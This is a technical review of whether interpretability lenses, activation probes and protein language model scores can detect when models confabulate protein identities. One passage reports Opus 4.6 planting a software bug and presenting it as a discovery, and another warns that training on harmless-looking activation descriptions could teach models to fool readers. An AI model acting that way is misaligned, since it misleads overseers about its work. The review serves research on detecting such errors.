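In one example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the raw sequence of GFP, the glowing jellyfish protein. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the protein's biological function appeared in the readout. The researchers compared this with two older methods. The logit lens, which skips the correction by $J_\ell$, produced mostly noise. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output, gave the next letter of the sequence. The function was therefore present inside the model even when it only had to predict the next amino acid.

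The researchers also tried an experimental extension, the oracle lens, that produces short phrases instead of single tokens. They applied it to GFP in Haiku 4.5, at the fragment "ft". In the standard GFP sequence, FT appears only once, at residues 8 and 9, so any sign of the protein's function at that point would have to come from its well-known opening letters.

This is direct evidence that a model can turn a string of residues into a concept that it could put into words, but much weaker evidence that it can read sequences in general. The model most likely recalled a famous sequence. Most frontier models can reproduce GFP's sequence from memory, and in Tu's test Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, from about the same period as Sonnet 4.5, did hardly any better on real obscure proteins than on shuffled ones. Showing that the model can infer a protein's family would require a similar readout for a new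 relative of GFP, and that readout should disappear for a shuffled copy.

The lens might also miss real recognition. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part of the activation that the lens reads. Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Predicting the next residue may be similarly automatic, in which case a model could continue a protein correctly without any family name appearing in the lens. This might explain how a model can predict residues well in families it cannot name.

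What the lens shows also depends on what the model is asked to do. The lens showed no numbers when Claude had to continue a passage with the right line length, but it showed them when Claude had to report the length. Anyone who uses the lens on a protein should therefore ask for its identity before giving the sequence, so that the model is more likely to put the answer into words as it reads.

### Can the lens expose an invented name?

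A clear readout can still name the wrong protein, because the lens shows what a model is inclined to say, and a model that confabulates is inclined to say something false. If Neon had represented ASPRV1 as DDI2 before answering, an ideal lens would have shown DDI2. The readout can also include related ideas. After Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, the readout included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". A protein might similarly bring up several members of its family, with no indication of which is correct.

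The lens is also limited to single tokens, so it would break up most protein names and nearly all accessions. A variant called the template lens can handle longer terms from a list drawn up in advance. The researchers built it for about 12,700 common words, and in principle others could build one for protein families. The researchers also cannot make sense of some readouts, and do not know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they fail to recognise.

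Words that signal doubt or invention may be more useful to look for than names. In one test before its release, Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to add the bug, before any such word appeared in its own text. Researchers could check whether similar words appear when a model makes up an accession. Such words may well not appear, because a model that misidentifies a protein may have no sign that anything is wrong, whereas a model that fabricates a bug has evidence of its own actions in its context.

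### Natural language autoencoders

The second tool produces whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to work as a pair. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error

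$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2,$$

where $V$ is the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor. The team measured success by the share of the variation between activations that the pair recovers. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The finished pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. They are readable because the team first trained both models, which start as copies of the model under study, on summaries of ordinary text. Whether they are true must be checked separately. In one check, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and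 steered the model with the difference. About half the time, Opus 4.6 switched to the new rhyme. The tool also improved during training on five tests in which the researchers knew what information an activation should contain, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

The descriptions contain confabulations, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the original texts. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. These checks cover only claims about the text, because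 nobody has an independent record of what the model was thinking.

The verbaliser's errors resemble a near miss on a protein, getting the theme right but inventing the detail. This makes it awkward to use on sequences. If its description of an activation mentioned DDI2, the model under study might have settled on that name, or the verbaliser might have picked up only "aspartic protease" and made up the rest. The verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so it may well share the tendency to fill in a familiar name. A protein family mentioned at dozens of positions along the sequence would be more trustworthy than a protein name mentioned at one.

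### Objections and replies

Gurnee and colleagues raise a more basic objection to natural language autoencoders. The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so the verbaliser could learn to write false statements that the reconstructor has learned to exploit, making the descriptions a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, which should destroy a code that depends on exact wording. The reconstructions got only slightly worse.

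That reply answers only part of the objection. When the team deleted individual claims, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the text damaged it more than removing unrelated ones. A false detail can help the reconstructor by conveying the right theme, so training does little to discourage it. For proteins, naming the wrong member of a family could help the reconstructor nearly as much as naming the right one.

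A blog essay, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, adds that the descriptions depend on which layer researchers examine, and that even repeated themes need independent confirmation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree. They use the tool to suggest hypotheses, which they then test with other methods. In one case they confirmed a suspicion by finding faulty examples in the training data. The essay also warns against rewarding models for activations that produce harmless-looking descriptions, since this would teach them to satisfy the reader. The same risk would arise if a developer trained a model to show internal signs of uncertainty whenever it named a protein wrongly.

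The Jacobian lens has no trained verbaliser that could invent details, and outsiders can repeat the calculation on open models. *JLence*, an independent project, rebuilt it for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and checked its derivatives numerically to within 1 to 2%. Much of the outside discussion has been about consciousness. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see close similarities between what the lens reads and the "global workspace" their theory proposes for the human brain. Even if they are right, a model could hold a wrong protein name in such a workspace as easily as a correct one.

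## Can a probe separate recognition from confabulation on biological sequences?

A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which activations tend to accompany wrong answers. It does not turn activations into words, as the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders do. No published study seems to have trained a probe to predict whether a general-purpose model has identified a protein correctly. The same may be true of DNA, though that is less certain. The best available evidence therefore comes from work on general questions, where probes have had mixed results.

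### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher asks an open model 10,000 questions and marks each answer right or wrong. For each question, the researcher also records one activation, a vector $h$ of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is wrong:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

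Here $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on questions left out of training.

A probe learns the distinction its labels make, and labels of "right" and "wrong" do not quite separate recognition from confabulation. They mark a lucky guess as right even though nothing supported it, and they mark a database error as wrong even when the model recalled it from training. Lucky guesses are rare for exact protein names but common for broad classes such as "membrane protein".

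The researcher also has to choose a layer and a token. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found that the best layer usually lay between the middle and the end of the network, typically layer 25 of 36 for Qwen3 8B. They took activations either just before the answer began or near its end. An activation from before the answer can show only how likely the model is to get the question right, while one from near the end can also reflect the answer it gave.

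Choosing which token to probe is harder with sequences, because a token often covers several residues, in which case no activation corresponds to a single residue. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) reports this problem for the protein language model ProtGPT2 and uses that model only for tasks about whole proteins. For identification, it is more practical to probe the last token of the prompt or the tokens of the protein's name in the answer.

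### Results on general questions

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34", using a language model's activations as it read them. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and got an average accuracy of 83% from its middle layer. However, many of the false statements were absurd, including one about flying zebras, and the model had not written them.

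Servedio and colleagues then used the model's own answers to trivia questions. They asked each question ten times and kept only those the model got right about half the time. With Llama 2, the probe's average accuracy fell to between 56% and 59%, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The choice of questions probably explains much of this drop. In an ordinary set, a probe can do well by detecting which questions are hard for the model. Here, all the questions were about equally hard, so the probe had to judge each answer. Llama 2 is an old and fairly small model, and a newer model's activations might contain more information about whether an answer is right.

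Mrykhin and Malykh did not control for difficulty in this way, and most of their linear probes did better. Across three Qwen3 models, the linear probes' AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.82 on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. Their improved method, which also adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input, scored between 0.52 and 0.88. They trained and tested each of these probes on the same kind of question. With Gemma 3 12B, they also trained probes on two of the three question sets and tested them on the third. There, the linear probe scored only 0.51 to 0.57, and the improved method 0.52 to 0.63.

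Even a change of language can make a detector fail. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) translated 772 English questions into Arabic, trained detectors on one language and tested them on the other. Their detector is a small neural network that uses the probabilities of the output tokens and the changes in activations and attention between layers. GPT-4o labelled the answers. The table gives the AUROC.

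| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Aya | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Phi-4-mini's detector performed almost as well when the language changed. SILMA's score fell below 0.5, so it tended to rate right answers as riskier than wrong ones. The test sets had only about 200 questions, so small differences may be noise. Aya's detector did better on a second Arabic set when trained on the translated questions (0.86) than when trained on that set itself (0.80). A probe trained on ordinary questions might therefore work on protein sequences, but it would need testing there before anyone could rely on it.

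Some high scores come from flaws in the tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six sets of questions. Four of the sets put the correct answer and an invented one together in the prompt. On one of these, a simple comparison of the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. In the other two sets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, models answered freely. The best probes reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which tests whether an answer is faithful to the documents supplied with the question.

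### Probes for invented names and codes

The studies above judge whole answers, but a protein answer can combine a correct family with an invented name or accession. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained probes that score every token as Qwen2.5-7B writes a long text. A Claude model with web search had labelled each name, date and citation as supported or not. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.51 for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. It caught 69% of the invented material and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. But the reported accuracy and AUROC are identical to four decimal places, so one of them is probably a mistake.

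Next-token entropy is also a weak baseline. A detector can use much more of a model's output, including the text itself and how much repeated answers agree. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what activations add once a detector already uses all of this. They compared two scores:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(S + H) - \text{AUROC}(S),$$

where $S$ is the output-side information and $H$ the activations. $S$ combined the prompt, the code or option the model gave, the wording and length of the answer, token probabilities and agreement across samples.

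One of the two tasks closely resembles asking for an accession number. The model received a description of a hacking technique or software weakness and had to give its code in the public catalogues ATT&CK or CWE. An answer counted as wrong if it included a code that did not exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Task and model | Output only | Activations only | Both | Gain |
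|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Codes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The activations did well alone but added little to the rest. For Qwen's codes, the gain rose to 0.004 when Li and colleagues turned each code into a statement that it exists and took the activations from that statement. The gains on codes were small partly because there was little room to improve. In all four rows, the activations closed 14% to 17% of the gap to a perfect score, so by that measure they were about equally useful on both tasks.

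A classifier given only the text of the code reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. Codes could appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could learn which ones do not exist. Li and colleagues could not estimate how well the method works on codes it has not seen. UniProt has far more possible codes, so fewer would recur. But a detector of fabricated accessions could still do well just by counting characters, because a guessed ten-character accession is nearly always fabricated, while a guessed six-character one often belongs to a real record.

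The labels also fail to mark misassigned codes as errors, because a real code for the wrong technique counted as correct. For proteins, a probe would be most useful for detecting this kind of error, since a database lookup already catches fabricated accessions but can miss a real accession given for the wrong protein.

### What might a probe on proteins detect instead?

A probe trained on protein answers could reach a high AUROC without detecting confabulation. Fame is the most obvious shortcut. Suppose a model answers questions about 100 famous and 100 obscure proteins, with these results:

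| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Famous proteins | 90 | 10 |
| Obscure proteins | 20 | 80 |

A probe that detects only whether a protein is famous, and rates every obscure one as risky, would have an AUROC of 0.85. Among the obscure proteins alone, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it would give the 20 right answers and the 80 wrong ones the same score, so it would not help someone with an unfamiliar sequence. A probe could plausibly learn this shortcut, because the known-entity features found for people's names respond to whether a name is familiar to the model rather than whether the model's answer is right.

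A probe can also use composition as a shortcut. Designed proteins often have an unusual mix of residues. If a model misidentifies most designed proteins, a probe can score well by detecting that mix, but it will then wrongly flag natural proteins with a similar mix.

Prompt length can also contribute to a probe's accuracy. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's program will pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66. To check that the probe was not just measuring length, the researchers estimated how each activation value changes with length and subtracted that effect. The same correction would work for proteins, where prompt length mostly reflects the number of residues. It removes only linear effects, so a probe could still detect that very short and very long proteins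 are both hard.

Shuffled copies introduce their own shortcut, because nearly all proteins start with methionine (M) and shuffled copies rarely do. The insulin precursor has two methionines among its 110 residues, so a shuffled copy starts with M only about 2% of the time. A probe could therefore tell most real sequences from shuffled ones by the first letter. Models can learn such a rule. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) traces how ESM2-8M, a tiny protein language model, predicts an initial M. The model bases this prediction on the position rather than on evidence in the sequence, and makes it even when the sequence starts with another residue. Shuffling all but the first residue would remove this shortcut.

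Existing probes on protein language models do not settle the question, because they predict properties of the sequence, not whether an answer is right. One of them, *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026), tests whether parts of a model respond to 110 annotated features, mostly domains and motifs, and has a useful control. It takes the residues with and without a feature from the same proteins, so a part of the model cannot score well just by responding to particular proteins.

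### A fair test

A fair test would need several groups of proteins, because each one allows a different shortcut.

| Group | What a good answer requires | What a probe might detect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known proteins | Recall | Fame |
| Little-studied proteins with known relatives | Family inference | Size of the family |
| DUFs | Memory of an arbitrary family code | Absence of papers |
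| Proteins published after training | Family inference | Close relatives in the training data |
| Designed proteins | Inference from the fold or active site | Odd composition |
| Shuffled copies | Abstention | Missing M at the start, broken repeats |

The researcher would ask the model for the protein's family, name and accession number separately, and label each answer right or wrong. Abstentions would get neither label, but the researcher should report how many there were, because a model that answers only when it is nearly certain makes few errors for a probe to detect.

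The training and test sets should contain different protein families. If kinases appear in both, the probe can learn that the model is usually right about kinases, just as a classifier can learn which ATT&CK codes do not exist. Splitting by protein is not enough, because close relatives can still appear in both sets.

The researcher should also calculate the AUROC within each group, because a probe could score well on pooled data by telling famous proteins from designed ones. Shuffled copies need separate treatment because any specific protein name for one is wrong, which leaves no right answers for comparison. The researcher can still use them to check whether the probe flags the names a model gives them. The three frontier models in Mungall and Joachimiak's domain test assigned a domain to at most one of the 60 shuffled copies, so this check would work better on a model that makes the mistake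 more often.

The probe then has to improve on simpler information, $S$, as in the comparison by Li and colleagues. For proteins, $S$ should include length, composition, family size, the number of papers about the protein, the text of the answer, token probabilities and the semantic entropy of repeated answers. Family size is only a control, because someone with an unknown protein cannot look it up. If the probe's improvement disappears when the researcher adds family size to $S$, the probe was mostly detecting large families.

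A stricter comparison uses several answers about the same protein. If a model calls a protein ASPRV1 in five samples and DDI2 in five others, the protein's fame, length, composition and family size are the same in all ten, so a probe cannot use them to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. It would have to use activations from the answer itself, because those from before the answer are identical in every sample. The trivia results of Servedio and colleagues suggest that separating the answers this way would be difficult.

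This comparison leaves out proteins for which a model gives the same wrong name every time. Repeated sampling also misses those errors, so a probe could help most there. To include them, the researcher would have to compare different proteins and rely on the controls for fame and family size.

Such a test also needs far more proteins than existing studies have used. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.86. Comparing two detectors on the same answers is somewhat more precise, but a gain of 0.04 could still easily be noise. Li and colleagues had about 1,750 multiple-choice questions per model, and their interval for the gain of 0.039 was 0.026 to 0.052. A test on proteins would need a similar number of answers in each group that matters. Collecting that many is feasible for families and accessions, which software can grade, but hard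 for designed proteins and descriptions of function.

### Who could run it?

Training a probe requires access to the model's activations. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the best-documented knowledge of little-studied sequences, but they are closed, so outsiders can't probe them. Outsiders can probe the open-weight models in Tu's next-residue test, but those models did hardly any better on real proteins than on shuffled ones, so they may recognise little apart from a few famous sequences. A probe could fail on them because there was no recognition to detect, and that failure would be little evidence about Claude.

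Open models may still be suitable for probing despite low next-residue scores. In Mungall and Joachimiak's smaller replication of Tu's test, Gemini 4 Neon had no detectable advantage on real sequences, but it named a correct Pfam family for nearly half of the ordinary proteins in the domain test. A sensible first step would be to give open models the same domain test and choose one that gets a fair number of families right and a fair number wrong.

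Anthropic could run the full test on Claude, since it already records activations for the Jacobian lens. Outsiders could try a partial solution by running another model's answer through an open "observer" model and using the observer's activations for the probe. *Grounding Probes* (2026) concludes that this can detect unsupported text, including text from closed models. Most of its evidence comes from RAGTruth, but this is hard to reconcile with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's finding that every method performed close to chance there. The training and test answers also share annotation rules, so the probe may have learned those rules instead of what makes a claim unsupported.

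Mrykhin and Malykh also tested probes on trivia answers written by other models. The detector based on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, was usually the best, whichever model had written the answer. This is likely because a larger model knows more of the facts. If so, the approach would work badly for unfamiliar proteins, because a model that can't extract information from the residues could judge only whether a name sounds plausible, and confabulated protein names usually do.

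Another option is to fine-tune an open model on pairs of sequences and names, holding back some families entirely. The researcher would then know which proteins the model had seen during fine-tuning, and could label recall, family inference and guessing much more reliably than with a commercial model. But a probe that works on such a model might not work on Claude, which learned about proteins differently.

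### What a flag would mean

Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms if confabulations are rare. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of confabulated answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it leaves alone. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are confabulated, the chance that a flagged answer really is a confabulation is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \cdot \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \cdot \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}.$$

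The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers when both sensitivity and specificity are 90%.

| Confabulated answers | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right | Unflagged answers that are confabulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 80 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |

As models improve, a larger share of the flags from a probe of fixed quality are therefore false alarms. In the domain test, 31 of the 40 Pfam accessions from Opus 4.6 were wrong, compared with 8 of 70 from Fable 5.2. If those error rates held and the probe worked equally well on both models, about 97% of its flags would be correct for Opus 4.6 and 54% for Fable 5.2.

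The 90% sensitivity and specificity are also optimistic. Reaching them would take an AUROC of about 0.965, assuming the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The linear probe for Qwen3 8B on trivia had an AUROC of 0.76, which under the same assumption corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 69%. If 5% of answers were confabulated, only about one in nine of the answers that probe flagged would be a confabulation.

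Whether that is good enough depends on how the flags are used. If a flag only triggers a database search, 95 unnecessary searches per 1,000 answers are a minor burden. If software hides every flagged answer, it hides 95 sound identifications along with 45 bad ones. When 5% of answers are confabulated, a probe with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.5% for 90% of its flags to be right.

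## Can protein language models tell when a sequence is unfamiliar?

Researchers have not tested probes of general-purpose models on protein identification, but they have measured how unfamiliar sequences are to protein language models. Many of these models are open, so anyone can read the probability they give each residue and the activations behind it. Both separate most real proteins from random strings, but this doesn't show whether the name or function given to a protein is right.

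### Pseudo-perplexity

Because ESM-2 predicts hidden residues, a researcher can hide each residue of a protein in turn and record the probability that the model gives to the correct one. Pseudo-perplexity, as *Large scale paired antibody language models* (2024) defines it, summarises these probabilities for a protein of $L$ residues:

$$\text{PPPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\right),$$

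where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the protein with residue $i$ hidden. A model that predicts every residue with certainty scores 1, and one that gives all twenty amino acids equal odds scores 20. Suppose a model gives the correct residues of a four-residue chain probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05. Their product is 0.01, so the pseudo-perplexity is $0.01^{-1/4} \approx 3.2$, about the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely residues.

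Calculating pseudo-perplexity exactly requires a separate run of the model for every residue, so researchers often use shortcuts. *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation* (2024) describes a way to estimate it in a single run. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, instead hid 15% of the residues at a time and averaged over three random selections. With ESMC-600M, a newer relative of ESM-2, the median pseudo-perplexity was 3.2 for proteins from cellular organisms and 15.3 for viral proteins. Shuffled and random sequences scored highest.

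The researchers also tested 1,723 cellular proteins that Swiss-Prot released after the model came out, and their median pseudo-perplexity was 5.3. The model could not have memorised those entries, so it probably predicted them from related proteins. Low pseudo-perplexity can therefore come from this kind of inference as well as from recall.

A natural, functional protein can still have a high value. Viral proteins, for example, work well but are scarce in the training data, which contain about 119 clusters of cellular sequences for every viral one. Viruses also evolve under different pressures, so more data might not close the whole gap between viral and cellular proteins. Increasing model size from 300 million to 6 billion parameters raised the share of human-virus proteins with values below 5 from about 5% to 17%. Values improved much more for retrovirus proteins, many of which have relatives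 in cells, than for those of influenza viruses and herpesviruses.

### Why a low score can mislead

Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, found that many of the protein domains ESM-2 predicted best consisted of repeated motifs. When they added a second copy to the end of ordinary domains, the pseudo-perplexity fell to about 1. The same happened with doubled random sequences, which contain no biology for a model to have learned.

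ESM-2 was copying each hidden residue from the other copy. At one position, where the correct residue was tryptophan, it had favoured large water-repelling residues. When the researchers changed the matching residue in the second copy to lysine, which is charged, the model predicted lysine with near certainty. The effect persisted when half the positions in the second copy differed, so it can also distort the scores of natural proteins whose repeats have diverged. The effect depends on the model's design, since the score of another model, LC-PLM, fell only gradually as repeats accumulated. Scoring one repeat on its own would be a simple way to check for this problem.

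Pseudo-perplexity also depends on which proteins a model has seen most. *Large scale paired antibody language models* reports that antibody sequences score much lower in models trained on antibodies than in general protein models. Since the sequences are the same, the score describes how well a protein matches one model's training data. A low score does not require any knowledge of function either, since ProGen3 predicts well in domain of unknown function (DUF) families.

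### Comparing a protein with random sequences

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole protein. The usual way to make one is to average the activations $h_i$ of its residues:

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i.$$

Related proteins tend to have similar embeddings, so biologists use embeddings to search for relatives and as input to tools that predict function or stability. But a model will produce an embedding for any string of amino-acid letters, including a meaningless one.

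R. Prabakaran and Yana Bromberg of Emory University published a check for this in *Nature Methods* in 2026. As Clark (2026) reports in *Accuracy test for protein language models shines light into AI ‘black box’*, they embedded natural proteins together with randomly generated ones. Most of the natural proteins landed in one area and the random ones in another, which the researchers called the "junkyard". Their random neighbor score, which Bromberg Lab's *Random Neighbor Score* defines in words, is the share of synthetic sequences among a protein's nearest neighbours:

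$$\text{RNS}_k(x) = \frac{|N_k(x) \cap R|}{k},$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours and $R$ is the set of random sequences. If 15 of a protein's 20 nearest neighbours are random, its score is 0.75, and the model has probably captured little that distinguishes it from noise.

The score also depends on the share of random sequences in the comparison set. If real and random sequences were completely mixed, the average score would be 0.5 in a set that was half random and 0.9 in one that was nine-tenths random. A cut-off chosen for one set therefore does not apply to another.

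Bromberg Lab reports that poor embeddings often fail to capture meaningful biology and have the same properties as those of random sequences. Users could screen them out before running a prediction tool. *On the limits of marginal protein folding stability* applies the idea to simulated evolution, where proteins accumulate so many artificial mutations that their embeddings may move towards those of random sequences. Predictions of their stability could then reflect gaps in ESM-2's training rather than the proteins' physics.

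The random neighbor score probably overlaps with pseudo-perplexity. In ESMC-600M, Bigot and colleagues found that a single direction accounted for 73% of the variation among the embeddings of real, shuffled and random sequences, and that a protein's position along this direction had a 0.96 correlation with perplexity. But embeddings also contain information that perplexity doesn't capture. A linear classifier on the embeddings of the largest ESMC model identified 97% of human-virus proteins while wrongly flagging 1% of cellular ones, whereas perplexity alone identified 39%. So a model may predict a protein's residues badly and still produce a useful embedding of it.

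A good random neighbor score cannot confirm a label, because the score is calculated without the label. ASPRV1 would have the same score whether a tool called it ASPRV1 or DDI2. Averaging also dilutes small changes. In a protein of 300 residues, each contributes only 1/300 of the embedding, so replacing one catalytic residue might barely change the embedding even if the enzyme stopped working. Natural enzymes can pose the same problem, since some pairs share more than 90% of their residues but have different functions (Boger, Chithrananda and colleagues, 2025, *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees*).

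A reliability score trained on right and wrong labels can address this more directly. ProtTale, Bromberg Lab's system for describing proteins in words, includes one. On 1,031 Swiss-Prot proteins held out at 40% identity, using the score as a simple filter raised the rate of confident matches with the true function from 26.5% to 44.4%. A continuous version of the score raised it to 90%. These filters improve accuracy by discarding answers, so the number of proteins that remain matters as much as the percentage.

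### Unfamiliar is not the same as new

LeAnn Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* reports a test of whether embeddings can find proteins that are new to science. The test used about 600 proteins of unknown function from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. ESM-2 placed about 90 of these proteins far from every protein of known function, in clusters that looked like undiscovered families.

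A database search contradicted this. It found near-identical sequences for 94% of the 600 proteins and no relative for only 32. Only seven of the 90 were among those 32, and chance alone would produce about five. Most of the matching entries were uncharacterised, so the search showed that the proteins were already known but not what they do. Goodfire's research software ran these experiments and drafted the report under the authors' review.

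The embeddings were still useful for predicting function. A classifier trained on them was 60% accurate at assigning broad functional roles to proteins with no detectable relative, compared with about 16% for standard search methods. Its high-confidence predictions were about 90% accurate, but it made such predictions for only 61 of the 600 unknown proteins.

### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

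Anyone who uses embeddings to find related proteins has to decide how similar two proteins must be to count as a match. Raw scores can be hard to interpret. For example, Protein-Vec, a search model that Boger and colleagues used, gives nearly all pairs a score between 0.9995 and 1. *near neural embeddings for amino acid relationships*, which introduces a competing search method, warns that protein language models appear prone to frequent false labelling in searches.

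UniProt screens names written by ProtNLM with a minimum model score. Conformal prediction also uses a cut-off, but chooses it from examples so that the error rate meets a stated limit. For a query protein $x$, the search returns every database protein $y$ whose similarity $f(x,y)$ reaches the cut-off $\lambda$:

$$C_\lambda(x) = \{y : f(x,y) \ge \lambda\}.$$

The user then defines an error, such as the share of returned proteins that do not have the same Pfam domains as the query, and sets a limit $\alpha$, such as 10%. Calibration proteins with known domains show how large the error $\ell$ is at each cut-off. The method picks a cut-off $\hat\lambda$ for which

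$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(X, C_{\hat\lambda}(X)\right)\right] \le \alpha$$

for a new protein $X$. To achieve this with a finite number of examples, it leaves a small margin. For the share of true relatives that a search misses, the average error on $n$ calibration proteins must be at most $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$. With 100 proteins and a limit of 10%, that is 9.1%. The share of false matches does not change steadily with the cut-off, so Boger and colleagues used a variant for it, whose guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of calibration proteins.

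The guarantee holds even if the search model is poor, but a poor model will find few of the right proteins. With false matches limited to 10%, Protein-Vec retrieved only about a quarter of the true ones. The method can also abstain by returning nothing. The researchers gave CLEAN, a model that assigns enzyme numbers, part of an antibody against the COVID-19 virus. CLEAN's two standard selection rules labelled the fragment an enzyme, while the conformal rule correctly returned no enzyme number.

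Everything depends on an assumption called exchangeability. The new protein must be like one more random draw from the source of the calibration proteins, so that swapping it with any of them would make no statistical difference. Even then, the guarantee covers the average protein rather than each kind of protein. Suppose 90% of the calibration proteins come from well-studied families, where 5% of matches are false, and 10% come from distant families, where 55% are false. The overall rate is

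$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 55\% = 10\%,$$

which meets the limit even though most matches for distant proteins are wrong. If half the proteins in a newly sequenced microbe came from distant families, the same cut-off would give 30% false matches.

This matters for the study's main example, a bacterium called Syn3.0 whose genome scientists had cut down to the genes it needs to live. When its creators published it, nearly 20% of its protein-coding genes had no known function because searches had found no characterised relative. Boger and colleagues found matches for 39.6% of these genes, using a method meant to limit false matches to 10%. The true rate could well be higher, because the method was calibrated on curated UniProt proteins, while the Syn3.0 genes were included because ordinary searches had failed. The researchers found similar error rates for UniProt proteins from two successive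 periods, which supports the calibration for ordinary new entries but not for these genes.

Another experiment used a cut-off that was expected to miss 1% of relatives in a catalogue of known structures. On 2.3 million predicted structures, the same cut-off missed about 18% of the strong structural matches on average. Both the proteins and the definition of a match had changed, so distance alone may not explain the failure, but the 1% miss rate did not hold in the new setting.

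One remedy would be to calibrate separately for distant proteins, perhaps grouping them by pseudo-perplexity, which Boger and colleagues suggest as a useful addition to protein search. This would require many distant proteins with known functions, but according to Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro*, fewer than 0.1% of the more than 250 million sequences in UniProt have experimental annotations. The calibration set also could not include families that nobody has sampled.

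### Passing an embedding to a general-purpose model

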